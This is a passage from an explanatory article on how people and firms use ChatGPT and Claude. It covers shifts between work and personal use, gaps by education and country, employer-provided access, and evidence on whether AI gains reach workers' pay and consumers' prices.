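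Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while non-work messages grew eightfold. Both early users and newcomers shifted towards personal use, so the change isn't only due to a different mix of users. About a tenth of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, 4.2% were about programming, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

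OpenAI has continued the series. The share of ChatGPT use for work kept falling through December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and personal use followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026. The newest edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 and covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

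These data exclude Codex and all employer-paid accounts. When a firm buys seats, its staff can move their work questions from personal accounts to the company's, and programmers who switch to Codex are no longer counted. Some of the fall in the work share therefore probably reflects work that people now do elsewhere.

The fall still matters to individuals because OpenAI values them partly for bringing in their employers as customers, and people who don't use ChatGPT for work are less likely to do that. But Axios points out that personal use suits advertising, so OpenAI could come to value the same people as an audience for ads.

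### Differences by education, income and country

*How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a post on the same economics blog, reports that the OpenAI study also compared about 130,000 users whose education and jobs appeared in public sources. Work accounted for 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one and 48% from those with some graduate education. The share was 57% in computer-related jobs and 40% in non-professional ones. The gap by education shrank by about half once the researchers allowed for other differences between the groups.

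About a third of messages in the whole sample concerned work, and even the lowest of the education figures is above that average. People whose careers are easy to find online probably use ChatGPT for work more than most.

Education makes more difference to whether people use ChatGPT than to how much users value AI. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 51% of American adults with only a bachelor's degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among people who already used AI, a degree made no significant difference to how much they valued it, and income made little difference.

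ChatGPT adoption in May 2025 was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that adoption has also grown faster since July 2023 in countries that rank lower on the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Fast growth from a low base can still leave a country further behind. If one country goes from 2 users per 100 people to 8 and another goes from 20 to 30, use in the first has quadrupled, but the gap between them has widened from 18 users per 100 people to 22.

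Claude's use has become more concentrated in the countries that use it most. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) puts the top 20 countries at 48% of the total after adjusting for population, up from 45%. OpenAI sells its Go plan cheaply in poorer countries and credits low-cost access for some of its growth there. By contrast, Claude's cheapest individual plan is $20, and many of its users are programmers.

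### How individuals and businesses use Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index uses a model to classify conversations, much as OpenAI does, but it also covers requests that customers' software sends through the API. The September 2025 edition was the first to examine this business use.

In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people worked alongside the model in just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, its website for individuals and teams. They were learning, checking their work or improving something step by step. Most API requests handed over a whole task instead. Two kinds of API work at least doubled their share between November 2025 and February 2026: sales outreach, such as researching prospects and drafting emails to them, and monitoring markets and proposing trades.

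Personal conversations on Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of the total over the same three months. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays, while work stayed at about 46%. If only paid work counts as work, as in OpenAI's research, 54% of Claude.ai conversations fell outside work, compared with 73% for ChatGPT. Individual users resemble business customers more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which gives Anthropic more reason to keep its individual users.

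Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that work conversations about tasks typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about tasks typical of the worst-paid third. If people pay a flat fee, those doing highly paid work therefore get more compute for their $20. The report classified conversations by task because Anthropic doesn't know what each user earns. Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, a more powerful class of model, 54% of the time, compared with 10% of conversations in chat and in Cowork, the agent for office tasks.

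Experience seems to add to the benefit. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about four percentage points more often than newer users doing the same kind of task with the same model. Anthropic notes that practice could explain this, but the gap could also arise because people who got poor results stopped using Claude. If practice does help, individuals who get access later also miss the skill they would have built in the meantime.

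### Who gets AI through an employer

Many people use AI at work without a paid plan. Pew found that 28% of American workers had used ChatGPT for their jobs in 2025, up from 8% in early 2023. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey of March 2026, 49% of AI users said they used it for work, but only 26% had access to a paid subscription. Even if every subscriber used AI at work, nearly half of work users would have had only free tools, though some respondents may not have counted accounts their employers paid for.

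An employer's attitude, as well as its budget, affects whether workers use chatbots. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots are useful, including teaching, accounting, journalism and software development. Where employers encouraged the tools, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% elsewhere. Encouragement also narrowed the gap in use between men and women.

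Large firms use AI more often than small ones, though use does not rise steadily with size. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, found this pattern in a US Census Bureau survey, in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 3.7% to 5.4% between September 2023 and February 2024. Those percentages are now far out of date, but large firms still have an advantage because they can spread the cost of training and security checks over thousands of staff and may already have a contract through which to buy AI.

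Spending is much more concentrated than use, with five customers supplying about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. The benefits are spread more widely than the spending, because some of the largest buyers are probably software companies that build Claude into products for many other people.

An employee with a company account gets higher usage limits and better privacy without paying for them. But the employer chooses the tool and can take it away, and the employee loses access when they leave the job. Freelancers, unemployed people and most students have no employer to pay for an account.

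### Whether workers share the gains

A person who never uses AI can still gain from businesses using it, but only if this raises their wages, lowers the prices they pay or improves a service they use. Suppose AI lets a firm's staff do in 97 hours what used to take 100. The firm can raise wages, cut prices or answer customers faster. It can also employ fewer people or keep the saving as profit. Economists call the part of the gain that reaches workers or customers pass-through.

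Humlum and Vestergaard's study is the most direct test of whether gains from chatbots reach workers' pay. They linked their surveys from late 2023 and 2024 to official Danish records of pay and hours. They then compared workers who had taken up chatbots with similar workers who had not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after the tools arrived. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations studied and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

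Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the value of those savings reached workers as higher pay. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, 3% of working time is worth $1,500, so their pay would rise by $45 to $105 a year.

These results are solid for chatbots up to 2024, but they are a weak guide to 2026 because they predate agents that can work for hours alone. Pay also adjusts slowly, particularly in a country like Denmark, where collective agreements cover most workers.

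Research on American payrolls matches the Danish results on pay but not on jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed ones, while pay had hardly moved. The difference on jobs may be due to which workers each study could observe, because someone a firm never hires doesn't show up as a worker with lower pay.

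Evidence from AI companies is similar. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often required reorganising jobs around AI. Companies that agreed to talk to their supplier are not typical, but Anthropic has little commercial reason to publicise that its customers are hiring less.

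Anthropic's own workforce has changed similarly. By August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Code per employee, sales per representative and the number of contracts processed all rose. Junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of hiring, but their number may not have fallen because the company was growing so fast.

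If firms adjust to AI mainly by hiring less, existing employees keep their jobs and gain a useful tool, while people looking for a first job lose openings. Some of these job seekers pay $20 for their own AI subscription, which may help them write better applications, but they would be competing for fewer jobs because businesses use the same models.

Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to records of their use. People who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, while early-career workers worried most about losing their jobs. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, so the sample is far from typical.

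### Output, prices and services

National statistics have begun to show faster growth in output per worker. Imas changed the assessment in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, in March 2026 and now sees signs of AI in the American figures. According to The Decoder, this view is based on US economic growth at a rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and revisions that removed about 403,000 jobs from earlier estimates, which meant that fewer workers had produced more. But spending on data centres could account for some of that growth even if no one used AI more productively.

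The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* explains that companies often have to retrain staff and redesign their work before a new technology pays off, and that measured productivity can fall in the meantime. Weak productivity figures could therefore reflect either a small benefit or a large one that has yet to arrive.

Whether higher output lowers prices depends on how many competitors have the same tools. Suppose ten translation agencies each charge $100 for a document that costs them $90 to produce, and AI cuts the cost to $70. If only one agency has the AI, it can charge $99, win customers from the others and keep most of the saving. If all ten have it, competition should push the price towards $80. Customers therefore gain more when small firms can buy good models on roughly the same terms as large firms. Early access for selected companies and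 discounts for big buyers slow the fall in prices, while cheap open-weight models speed it up.

There is much less evidence on prices than on pay. Better service is even harder to measure, because an official price index can miss the improvement when a hotel answers guests in two minutes instead of two hours. GDP also leaves out the benefits of free access, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a measure called GDP-B that adds them.

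### The effect that no study has isolated

No study has measured how the providers' move towards business and government customers has affected individuals, separately from the effects of AI itself. The estimated surplus of American users rose by 58% between July 2025 and July 2026, while OpenAI was closing consumer products and Anthropic was earning most of its money from companies. That is good evidence against a large overall loss. But the surveys can't show whether the surplus would have risen more or less if the providers had kept their focus on consumers.

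Researchers could better estimate the effect on individual users by surveying them about one provider at a time, before and after a change driven by business demand. Suppose a provider tightened its limits, and the average value its subscribers placed on the service fell by $5 a month while the value Gemini subscribers placed on theirs rose by $3. The estimated loss from the change would be about $8 a month per subscriber. The comparison would be imperfect because some dissatisfied subscribers would have left for Gemini before the second survey. Google might also have changed its own limits for similar reasons.

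Even a clean comparison would capture only the short-term loss. Business customers pay for much of the research behind the models that individuals use, so a full estimate would also have to account for which models a provider could have afforded without them. OpenAI and Anthropic could measure the short-term loss, since they know who cancelled and how much each subscriber used their products before and after every change in limits, but neither has published such an analysis.
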